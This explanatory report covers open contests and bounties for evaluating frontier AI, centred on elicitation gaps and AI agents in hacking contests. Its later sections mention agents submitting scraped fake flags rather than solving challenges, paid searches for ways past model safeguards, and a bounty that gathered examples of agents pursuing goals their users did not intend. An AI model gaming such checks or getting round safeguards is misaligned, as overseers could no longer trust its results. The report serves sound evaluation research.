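# Open markets and public contests for evaluating what frontier AI can do

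## What is open evaluation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Open evaluation is the testing of AI models by anyone who chooses to take part, usually for a prize, rather than by a team appointed by a company or government. It is mainly used to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An operator runs the programme and sets its rules, a sponsor pays for it, and entrants compete. The operator and sponsor may be the same organisation. The programme can be a weekend contest, a standing offer of money or a public vote. Its supporters want AI companies and governments to use the results when they decide how to protect, release or restrict a model.

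Such decisions already depend on tests. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points to "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training until safety measures are in place, once its model reaches a certain level of ability. These commitments do little good if the tests fail to detect that ability. In a call for research proposals, the funder argued that the tests were not mature enough for this use because few measured dangerous skills at the relevant difficulty, nobody could predict well how later improvements would change a score, and outside testers had trouble getting access to models.

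### What a capability score measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it usually does or what its developer lets it do. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In computer security, the tasks often come from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), hacking competitions in which solving a challenge reveals a secret string, the "flag", that proves it was solved. Evaluators also use red teaming, in which they deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. They often target a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and rules meant to stop it from giving harmful help. A model that refuses a task because of its safeguards may still be able to do it.

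Success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. If a model solves a task and the check is sound, the model can solve that task. If it fails, the fault may lie in the model, or the evaluator may have given it too few attempts, the wrong tools or a confusing instruction. Judging risk depends on the highest score the model could get under any test set-up available to a determined user. An evaluator tries only a handful of those set-ups, so the best score they observe is a lower bound on the model's ability, and a low score does not prove that the ability is absent. Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance measured in a test and the performance a better effort would have elicited.

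The bound holds only if the scoring is sound. A model may have memorised the answers, or the evaluator may have tuned the set-up on the same tasks that produce the final score. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual guard against the second error, which is to tune on one set of tasks and test on another.

Much of elicitation is work on the scaffold, which is the software, tools and instructions that let a model act on a task over many steps. A model on its own takes in text and returns text. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, feeds back the results and prompts the model for its next action. In a simple design called ReAct, the model writes a thought, acts, reads the result and repeats. More elaborate scaffolds add a written plan, or another copy of the model that rates the work so far.

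Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy on the harder tasks differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, or by 14 points if runs spoiled by a software defect are counted as failures instead of excluded. The plainest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference. On the harder tasks, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

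Evaluators can also stop a test too early, because they cap the number of tokens (fragments of words) a model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the cap well above its usual level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, scores rose by an average of 11.9 points when the cap went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. On one software benchmark and one medical benchmark, the larger budget added only about 0.3 points, so more computing does not always help much. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a test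 with a fixed cap may miss more of what models can do as they improve.

Finding the best a model can do also requires a different kind of test from measuring its average performance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that an average requires a large sample, while a few tasks can be enough to show a model's best performance. A person can help the model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

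### Three elicitation gaps

The best-known case began with Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a suite of security tests by Manish Bhatt and colleagues. In some of the tests, a model had to exploit a memory flaw in a small program. The top score was 5% on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for its data. On a more varied group called "advanced memory corruption", the top score was 24%. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

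Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. It gave the model a program's entire source code and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room to reason and no chance to try the answer out. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts, inspect the program in a debugger and submit its answer to an automatic check. With up to 20 separate attempts per task, the top scores rose to 100% and 76%. The buffer-overflow instructions also never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw, and adding one sentence saying so raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 26% to as much as 72%.

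Part of the 76% was spurious because some of the programs contained an unintended and much easier way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the top score fell to 58%.

InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking tasks, has a similar history. In the original 2023 study, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) dropped 15 tasks they could not run properly and solved 95% of the rest. They used ReAct with a planning step, a larger set of tools, 30 turns instead of 10, and five attempts per task. A stronger model, o1-preview, did the planning. When GPT-4o did everything, it solved 92%.

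Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, later cited this as a rise from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o in five weeks, but the 40% was the older GPT-4's score. GPT-4o solved only 30% of the 85 tasks in a single attempt under the original set-up, so the gain with the same model was larger than the one they cited. Some of that gain may come from memorization, because the agent occasionally submitted the flag of a different task, and Turtayev and colleagues suspected that the models had seen part of the benchmark in training.

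Both teams changed the scaffold and the number of attempts. Their figures, with the easy crash removed from the memory-corruption tasks, are enough to roughly separate the effects of these changes.

| Test and model | Original set-up, one attempt | Original set-up, repeated attempts | New scaffold, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo (Glazunov and Brand) | 2% | 20% (20 attempts) | 100% (20 attempts) |
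| Advanced memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo (Glazunov and Brand, with an added crash detector) | 26% | 32% (20 attempts) | 55% (20 attempts) |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o (Turtayev and colleagues) | 30% | 50% (10 attempts) | 92% (5 attempts) |

Repetition alone accounts for between a fifth and a third of each rise. The rest needed somebody to rethink the test.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions and that untrained people can solve. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran every model in the same plain scaffold. In July 2026, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that this scaffold held back its model GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the two settings kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and the other condensed older material when the record grew long. With both on, the model scored 38.3%,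 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize then tested the next model both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard scaffold, which specialists in the benchmark had built, and 99.9% at $19,000 with one that retains the reasoning.

A test does not necessarily hide a large gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, checked whether the commercial coding scaffolds Claude Code and Codex would beat its own general ones. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither did. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples, or about half, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%.

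A high score can also mislead when the scaffold contains a person's solution to the task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize keeps hand-built scaffolds off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the general intelligence of the model alone. There is less reason to exclude them when testing whether a model could help a criminal, since criminals can write scaffolds too, but the result then applies only to the kind of task the scaffold was made for.

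### Who tests frontier models now

Developers test their own models, and some also bring in outside evaluators such as METR. A few governments have institutes that test models too. A developer has full access to its model and knows which settings matter, as the ARC-AGI-3 case showed, but it also has a stake in the results. Outside evaluators are less invested in the results but often don't know the model as well. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and expected capabilities.

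Evaluators also have little time. AISI planned for its standard round of tests, including manual elicitation, to take one to two weeks. Writing before February 2025, it acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could. AISI has gained experience since then, and the study by McFadyen and colleagues includes a preview model that Anthropic gave AISI to test.

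University research fills little of the gap. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that test language models. The median paper used models that scored 10.45 points below the best then available. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart on the same index. The lag was about 3.5 points in papers that gave the date of their tests. Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

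One reason not to rely on a single team is that several teams are more likely to find the set-up that makes a model succeed. If each team has a 20% chance of finding it, ten teams working independently have an 89% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The real benefit is smaller because teams read the same papers and borrow each other's tools. It also depends on a check that catches false successes, because more entrants will produce more of those too.

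The team that succeeds may be one nobody would have thought to appoint. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model repeatedly draft, criticise and repair a proof, and accepted the proof only after it passed five checks in a row. With this method, three commercial models each solved five of the six problems on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models had previously scored between 21% and 38%, even when each could pick the best of 32 drafts. ARC Prize (2025) verified that an outside team, Poetiq, had raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier ARC benchmark from 31% to 54%, though the cost per task rose from 81 cents to $31.

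### What an open programme can buy

A sponsor can pay outsiders for four different things, of which higher performance is closest to the cases above. An elicitation bounty is a payment to outsiders for getting higher performance from a model on a set task. Open-market elicitation is elicitation by any team that chooses to compete. Prizes for performance can attract many teams. ARC Prize counted 1,455 in its 2025 contest for the best score on its puzzles.

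Funders can also pay for new tests. Coefficient Giving funded Cybench, a benchmark of difficult capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, through an open call in 2023, and the British and American government institutes later used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

Third, buyers can pay for examples of flaws or misbehaviour, usually through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and privately report flaws in a system. For example, an AI company might pay for each new way round its safeguards. These programmes normally require coordinated disclosure, which means that the finder reports a flaw to those who can fix it before publishing it. Many also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules.

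Finally, a programme can collect judgements or forecasts about models. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' answers. Gringras and Salahshoor used the resulting ratings as a second scale of capability.

Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, make the fullest case for open elicitation. They call for "robust, open-market, real-time evaluations", which would be robust because the result no longer depends on one team's assumptions, and real-time because abilities change faster than occasional reports can track. They propose using capture-the-flag (CTF) contests. Organisers already hold hundreds of these a year, but Petrov and Volkov think tracks in which AI systems compete lack support. They argue that modest funding for prizes and coordination could establish a lasting system, which might need little or no further money once the tracks became popular. Developers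 would get a quick and cheap check on their internal tests.

The elicitation gaps that Petrov and Volkov cite are clearer evidence for making a second attempt than for involving a crowd. One expert team at Google produced the Naptime result, and four researchers produced the InterCode-CTF result. An open contest lets evaluators get a second attempt without knowing in advance who should make it, provided that capable people enter. Palisade tested this in March 2025 with two hacking competitions that offered $7,500 in prizes.

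## What happened when outside teams competed to get the most from AI at hacking?

Palisade ran the first contest, AI vs. Humans, on 14–16 March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises and competitions online. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Palisade chose challenges that entrants could solve entirely on their own computers, to make it easier for AI teams to take part. The AI agents had to work without human help and shared a leaderboard with the human teams.

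Petrov and Volkov had tried one of Palisade's agents on older challenges and picked a difficulty at which they expected AI to solve about half of the challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19 out of 20.

| Agent | Who entered it | Challenges solved | Rank among 403 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A start-up, uninvited | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | A frontier laboratory, invited | 19 | 30 |
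| Imperturbable | An individual, uninvited | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | Researchers, invited | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual, uninvited | 14 | 65 |
| ReAct with planning | Palisade | 14 | 66 |

Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) gives a slightly different count, with five of the eight AI teams solving 19 of the 20 challenges. No agent solved the last challenge, though 19 human teams solved all 20. Nobody established why the agents failed, but Hack The Box guessed that the challenge required inspecting a running program's memory or deciphering heavily scrambled code.

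Petrov and Volkov credit the result to crowdsourcing, but Palisade's own entries did nearly as well. One of them, Claude Code with added instructions for hacking contests, solved 19 of the 20 challenges, as many as any outside team, and finished one place below the best of them. Palisade could therefore have found those solutions without a contest, though the outside teams added evidence that several different scaffolds could reach the same score. The agent that Palisade had used to set the difficulty solved 14 challenges (70%), so they were also easier for AI than the organisers had intended.

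### Who entered, and how much work they did

Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that use AI for offensive security, expecting them to want the publicity of beating human hackers. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suspect that these companies either serve a few customers or already prove themselves in other ways, such as bug bounty rankings. They also invited three research groups and two frontier labs, and one group and one lab accepted. The other outside entrants volunteered.

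CAI, the best of the agents, was one of the volunteers. An evaluator who hired only from Palisade's invitation list would have missed it, which is a good argument for letting anyone enter. But the nine start-ups that stayed away are a reason to doubt that an open contest will draw the strongest teams. CAI's builders received only $750 for finishing first among the AI teams.

Those builders had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold. The person behind Imperturbable spent 17 hours and solved the same number of challenges, using Claude Code and a modified version of EnIGMA, an existing hacking scaffold. Much of that time went into rewording the instructions so that the model would examine a challenge before choosing a strategy and not just guess the flag.

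The comparison understates how much work elicitation takes. The 17 hours don't include the work other people had already put into EnIGMA and Claude Code, while the 500 hours produced a general framework that CAI's builders went on to use elsewhere. Also, only one challenge was left unsolved, so the contest scores could hardly reflect any benefit from the extra work.

### A harder contest

The AI agents fell much further short of a full score in the second contest. Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box competition, ran on 21–26 March 2025 with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first contest, but only CAI and Palisade took part, with four agents between them. CAI solved 20 challenges. Palisade's Claude Code solved five, and its two other agents solved three and two.

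About two thirds of the 62 challenges required an agent to interact with an external machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. That does not explain the whole difference, because roughly 20 challenges needed no external machine and Claude Code solved only five challenges in total.

This result is better evidence for open elicitation than the first contest, because an outside team solved four times as many challenges as the organisers' best agent did. But it comes from only one outside team, and Palisade could have repaired its scaffold without a contest.

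### How the agents ranked against people

A rank means little without the number of teams it is out of, and each contest has two plausible totals.

| Contest | Best agent's rank | Share of all registered teams | Share of teams that solved at least one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 20th | Top 5% of 403 | Top 13% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | Top 11% of 8,129 | Top 22% of 3,994 |

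Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI in Cyber Apocalypse outperformed 90% of humans. More exactly, it finished above 89% of registered teams and 78% of teams that solved at least one challenge. They report both figures but put the more flattering one first.

The registered total includes teams that signed up and never opened a challenge, so beating them is no evidence of skill. The smaller total leaves out teams that tried and failed, which an agent did beat. In NeuroGrid, a later Hack The Box contest, 958 of the 1,337 registered human teams attempted a challenge and 441 solved one, which suggests that many teams try and fail. If the same share of teams attempted a challenge in Cyber Apocalypse, CAI finished in about the top 15% of those that tried. Both contests were open to everyone from beginners to experts, so these percentages don't show how an agent ranks among professional hackers.

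Ranks also depend on both ability and speed. In AI vs. Humans, every team from 20th to 33rd place had solved 19 challenges, so the 13 places between CAI and Imperturbable reflect only speed. The top human teams kept pace with the agents, and their members told Palisade they had years of experience and knew the standard techniques for such problems.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CAI agent was in 22nd place in the Cyber Apocalypse competition when its builders switched it off after three hours. It fell to 859th while human teams kept working for days. The first rank compares the agent with people who had barely started, and the second includes days when it was not running. A fairer comparison would give agents and people the same amount of time, or report how many challenges each had solved after a given number of hours.

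### The one-hour time horizon

Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon, a measure that METR had introduced for software tasks. It expresses an AI's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that the AI can complete half the time. For each challenge, the analyst needs to know how long people took and whether the AI solved it. METR's method then fits a curve in which the AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

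p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task, t is the time people need for it, and k sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. For example, if h were one hour and k were 1, the AI would have an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

Petrov and Volkov estimate the agents' time horizon at about one hour. They say that agents can "reliably" solve challenges of that length, but a time horizon is the length at which an agent fails half the time. They also describe the hour as the time the median participant needs, although the graph behind the estimate uses the solving times of the top 1% of teams. They repeated the calculation with other groups and got results of a similar order of magnitude, which could still differ severalfold.

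The human times are an unreliable basis for estimating the horizon. Hack The Box starts the clock when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server, and stops it when they submit the flag. In a contest lasting several days, the recorded time can include meals, sleep and work on other challenges, which would make the tasks look longer than they were and inflate the estimate.

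Other errors could instead make the estimated horizon too short. Solving times exist only for people who solved a challenge, so the times for the hardest challenges come from the strongest players and may understate how long others would need. The agents also left many challenges unsolved because they stopped early or could not reach the necessary machine, and counting those as failures of ability would lower the horizon. The errors may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured them, so the one-hour figure is only a rough guide to what agents could do in March 2025.

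### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box attracted many more AI teams to NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025. Accounts of the contest seem to conflict. *Neurogrid CTF*, by an entrant known as 0ca, describes an AI-only competition between autonomous agents. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* describes AI teams with a "human in the loop" and compares them with human-only teams.

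The two accounts are consistent. Hack The Box ran parallel competitions on the same 36 challenges, one for people without AI and one in which AI agents were meant to solve them. People in the AI competition could still choose the models, restart the agents and steer them. 0ca solved nothing by hand, but told agents that had given up to try something else, and worked interactively with a model on five challenges. The results therefore show what people achieved by directing AI, and probably overstate what the agents would have done alone.

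The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Together, the 120 active AI teams solved 33, only one more than the best of them solved alone, so having many teams was mainly useful for finding the best one.

Hack The Box reports that, across all active teams, AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human teams. It divided the AI solve rate by the human solve rate for each challenge and averaged the results, so a challenge that very few human teams solved can have a large effect on the figure. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the set and the human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Among the top 5% of each group, Hack The Box's averaged ratio was also about 1.7.

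The strongest AI teams were about four times as fast as the strongest human teams. The evidence across all teams is less clear. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 1.4 times as fast as human teams, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average.

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a controlled comparison, but the teams chose which competition to enter. The people who signed up with AI agents may have been better hackers to begin with, or more willing to spend money and time.

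0ca's record is more useful for studying elicitation, because it follows one entrant through several set-ups. Grok 4.1 Fast, a free model, solved eight challenges in 0ca's own scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved ten more in the same scaffold. Sonnet 4.5 solved another five in the interactive sessions, and three more when 0ca moved it to Claude Code. On the last day, 0ca tried OpenAI's coding scaffold Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, which solved another four, including two the organisers rated hard.

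0ca finished fifth and later regretted not using the best systems sooner. Earlier experience had suggested that models could not solve hard challenges. The later set-ups had extra attempts as well as better models and scaffolds, so the record does not isolate the effect of any one change. It does show how low expectations can create an elicitation gap, because an evaluator who expects failure may not make the attempt that would succeed.

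### Has AI solved hacking contests?

CAI won the AI competition at NeuroGrid with 41 of 45 flags (some challenges had more than one). Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who built CAI, argue that AI has turned "Jeopardy-style" contests into a solved game. In these contests, teams earn points by solving separate challenges, and all the contests above used this format. CAI's builders work for Alias Robotics, which sells subscriptions to the model inside CAI, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

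Their evidence includes two more contests from 2025. The security company Dragos ran one on industrial control systems, with more than 1,200 teams. CAI was in first place after seven hours and finished sixth, with 32 of 34 challenges solved. The other contest, Pointer Overflow, lasted nine weeks and had 635 teams. CAI started on day 51 and came 21st.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the gap between CAI's early and final ranks to planned pauses. That explanation seems right for Cyber Apocalypse, where they stopped CAI after three hours. It is less convincing for the Dragos contest, where CAI scored its last points after about 20 hours and they stopped it after 24. By their own account, CAI had run out of challenges it was likely to solve.

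The paper also claims that CAI was 20 times as fast as human teams at NeuroGrid, because it earned in 64 minutes a score that took people more than 24 hours. But elsewhere the paper identifies the slower competitor as 0ca, another AI team, so the figure is evidence of a large difference between two AI systems, not between AI and people.

The claim that such contests were solved was premature in November 2025, since the best human team at NeuroGrid solved three challenges that no AI team did. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the last 5% or so of challenges had not been automated. They also say that winning contests does not prove an agent can do real security work, where information is incomplete and opponents adapt. They recommend attack-and-defence contests instead, in which each team protects its own systems while attacking the others'.

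### An agent alone against the best teams

Codegate 2026, held in Seoul on 23–24 July, tested an AI agent against a much stronger field. More than 3,300 people from 88 countries entered the qualifying round, and 20 teams reached the 24-hour final of the open division. KAIST, a South Korean university, and the Codegate Security Forum entered the "AI hacker" as a guest. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes it as an autonomous agent competing with human experts in real time.

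*'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026) reports that the agent finished 18th of 21. Its score would have placed it second in the junior division, where 20 finalists under 19 competed individually.

The rank of KAIST's AI hacker changed a great deal during the contest. 김 (2026), reporting from the hall in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, saw it in 18th place an hour after the start and in seventh three hours later. The organisers explained that many teams had solved challenges but were holding back their answers to check them. Each challenge also lost value as more teams solved it, so an early lead could shrink if other teams solved the same challenges. Rankings taken during a contest, including CAI's temporary first places, should therefore be read with caution.

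The human finalists were probably using AI as well. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that strategies for combining several AI models decided the winner. If the finalists were using AI, the agent lost to people with AI, and the result doesn't show how it would have done against people without it.

Codegate was a hard test, but it invited only one AI entrant, so no other team was competing to get more from the models. Like any single team's result, that entrant's 18th place is only a lower bound on what the models could do.

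### Agents inside human teams

By 2026, agents were also competing as members of human teams. That year, Hack The Box let corporate security teams register separate accounts for their agents in its annual contest, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 such accounts in 54 teams, of which 46 were active. They made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags.

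Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents, and Hack The Box does not claim that the agents caused their success. The accounts also show only part of the AI use, because a person could consult a model and submit the flag from their own account.

Fifteen teams solved every challenge in Hack The Box's 2026 contest, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26.1 hours in 2024. Hack The Box changed the number and mix of challenges over those years, and the entrants changed too, so AI is only one possible cause of the improvement.

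Some coverage doesn't clearly distinguish this contest from NeuroGrid. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* opens with the 2026 benchmark, but its headline refers to the 36 to 32 score from NeuroGrid, which took place eight months before Codegate and used older models.

### Do the contests still separate frontier models?

The clearest case of saturation, in which a test becomes too easy to distinguish its strongest entrants, is picoCTF, a contest Carnegie Mellon University runs for students and other learners. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 50 teams all solved every challenge in 2026. A year earlier, 1,500 points had separated first place from 50th. The median time until somebody solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five.

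Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools people used, but they think AI is the most likely explanation. They judged the challenges about as hard as before. Leaked answers would normally produce a late burst of solutions from weaker teams, but these solutions came from the start. A more talented group of entrants would not easily explain why returning participants improved less than in earlier years. The evidence is indirect, but the size and suddenness of the change make their explanation plausible.

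Open contests can also reward agents for finding answers instead of working them out. Some picoCTF participants said their agents had collected fake flags from outside websites and submitted them without checking. The contest's automatic check rejected these, but it would have accepted a real flag that someone had leaked. An operator who wants to measure hacking ability therefore needs new challenges and a record of how each agent reached its answer.

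Contests at the level of picoCTF now measure little about frontier models except speed and cost. Harder contests may still leave room for improvement, as NeuroGrid did in late 2025 and Codegate did for one agent in July 2026. That room can disappear quickly. 0ca noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 20% of the Cybench hacking tasks and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 86% ten months later.

Even a hard contest may not rank the models. CAI combined its builders' own model with Claude Opus 4.5, and 0ca used models from four developers in a single contest. Their scores depended on the models, the scaffolds, the budget and the people in charge. Such scores are useful to a government that wants to know what a determined team can do with the systems available on a given date. But to find out whether its new model is more dangerous than the last one, a developer needs a contest that keeps the other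 conditions the same.

Petrov and Volkov told CTF organisers that AI tracks would bring them publicity, more participants and new research, and offered Palisade's help. NeuroGrid was close to what they proposed, but other organisers have been more concerned with preserving a test of human skill. The Russian security company BI.ZONE banned language models and cut off internet access for its eight-hour CTFZone final in August 2026, according to Xakep's *BI.ZONE провела финал CTFZone 2026 в новом формате* (2026). The DEF CON CTF, one of the most prestigious hacking contests, penalised solutions produced by AI alone in its 2026 qualifying round but allowed any use of AI in the final, according to 이's *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*.

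The DEF CON final used the attack-and-defence format that CAI's builders recommend. This format has no fixed maximum, because the challenge grows as opponents improve. But a team's score depends on who else enters, so evaluators will find it hard to compare results from different years.

Open evaluation through existing contests also depends on people continuing to enter them. Contest organisers' own publications do not support a claim, which circulated in the technology press in 2026, that participation in public hacking contests had dropped by 70% since 2023. The press also claimed that Hack The Box and picoCTF had reported falling registrations. Kearns and colleagues count 39,349 picoCTF participants in 2019 and 14,286 in 2026, a fall of 64%, but they give no total for 2023 and do not attribute the fall to AI. Since 2020, picoCTF has kept its challenges open all year, so people no longer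 need to enter the contest to use them. Hack The Box's reports on NeuroGrid and the 2026 benchmark mention no decline.

South Korea's science ministry has run an AI hacking contest in a format closer to what a model evaluator would need. In *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, 안 (2026) reports that 260 teams entered and that the winners received their awards on 2 December 2026. The 40 finalist teams worked with four Korean models, and one task required them to build an agent that could solve security problems by itself. Giving every team the same models makes it easier to see how much a better scaffold adds. The announced awards rank only the teams. To compare the models as well, the organisers would have to assign each one to several teams of similar skill and publish the results by model.

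## What have open calls for tests, misbehaviour and safeguard failures brought in?

Organisations have issued open calls for new tests of AI models, examples of models misbehaving and ways past their safeguards. Checking an entry in a hacking contest takes almost no effort, because the entrant either has the flag or does not. Submissions to these open calls are harder to check, because someone has to decide whether a proposed test is sound, whether an agent really misbehaved or whether a safeguard really failed. The effort this takes limits how much an open call can usefully bring in.

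### New tests

In late 2024, UK AISI offered to pay outsiders for evaluations of how well models can act without supervision, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds that improved models' performance, so that its own tests would not underestimate what models can do.

Applicants first submitted an evaluation design, which the institute's technical staff reviewed. Those whose designs passed would receive £2,000 for computing and build the evaluation with feedback from the institute. The institute promised full payment only for finished work that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, which implies 15 to 150 hours of work.

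This was more like commissioning freelancers than running a contest. Applicants risked only the time needed to write a proposal, and the institute could turn down a bad idea before anyone had worked on it for weeks. Scaffolds had to run in Inspect, the institute's preferred testing software, so its staff could try them without rebuilding them.

The institute extended the application deadline by two weeks because interest was higher than expected. Its announcement doesn't include the number of applications and predates any results. Whether the bounty worked depends on how many of the evaluations the institute went on to use and whether any outside scaffold beat its own, rather than on the number of applications. Comparing the scaffolds would be especially valuable because it would directly test whether an open call can close an elicitation gap for a government evaluator.

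Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions on which models scored higher with larger token budgets, came from a much bigger call. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models, offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, and they could also become co-authors of the paper.

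To reduce the load on human reviewers, the organisers sent them a question only if several leading AI models had failed to answer it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, and the organisers published 2,500.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, checked a sample of the biology and chemistry questions against published research and concluded that about 29% of the official answers conflicted with it. The organisers' own review found expert disagreement on about 18% of questions of this type and 15% of the public set as a whole. Disagreement does not always mean that the official answer is wrong, but if 15% of the answers were wrong, a model that knew every subject perfectly would score only about 85%.

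The organisers filtered out questions that models answered correctly, which helps to explain the errors. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that the models can answer 80% of the sound questions. The filter then removes 80% of the sound questions but hardly any of the faulty ones, because a model's correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2)). Filtering with stronger models raises the share further.

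Human review could have removed the faulty questions, but it was expensive. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than about five minutes. They later invited the public to report errors, which removed some of the faulty questions but evidently not all. An open call can therefore produce a large, difficult test quickly, but the organisers still need to pay experts to check the answers, which may cost more than the questions did.

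### Examples of misbehaviour

OpenAI made an early attempt to collect public reports of ChatGPT's bad behaviour when it released the model. The ChatGPT Feedback Contest of December 2022 asked users to report problematic answers, especially harmful ones that could come up in ordinary use. It drew about 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of up to $500 in OpenAI credits. Because the number of prizes was set, the share of entries that won (1.3%) doesn't show how many reports OpenAI found useful.

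Later in 2025, Palisade, which had organised the two hacking contests that March, ran a more structured call for examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users had not intended. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that the programme ran from 5 August to 9 September and received 295 submissions. Nine won prizes totalling $3,750: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

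Each entrant had to supply a prompt, a description and a self-contained computing environment, in which Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3. A language model then read the logs and flagged the cases that seemed to show real misalignment, and people analysed all the examples and chose the winners. Because Palisade could run each example itself, the judges did not have to rely on a screenshot or an entrant's word.

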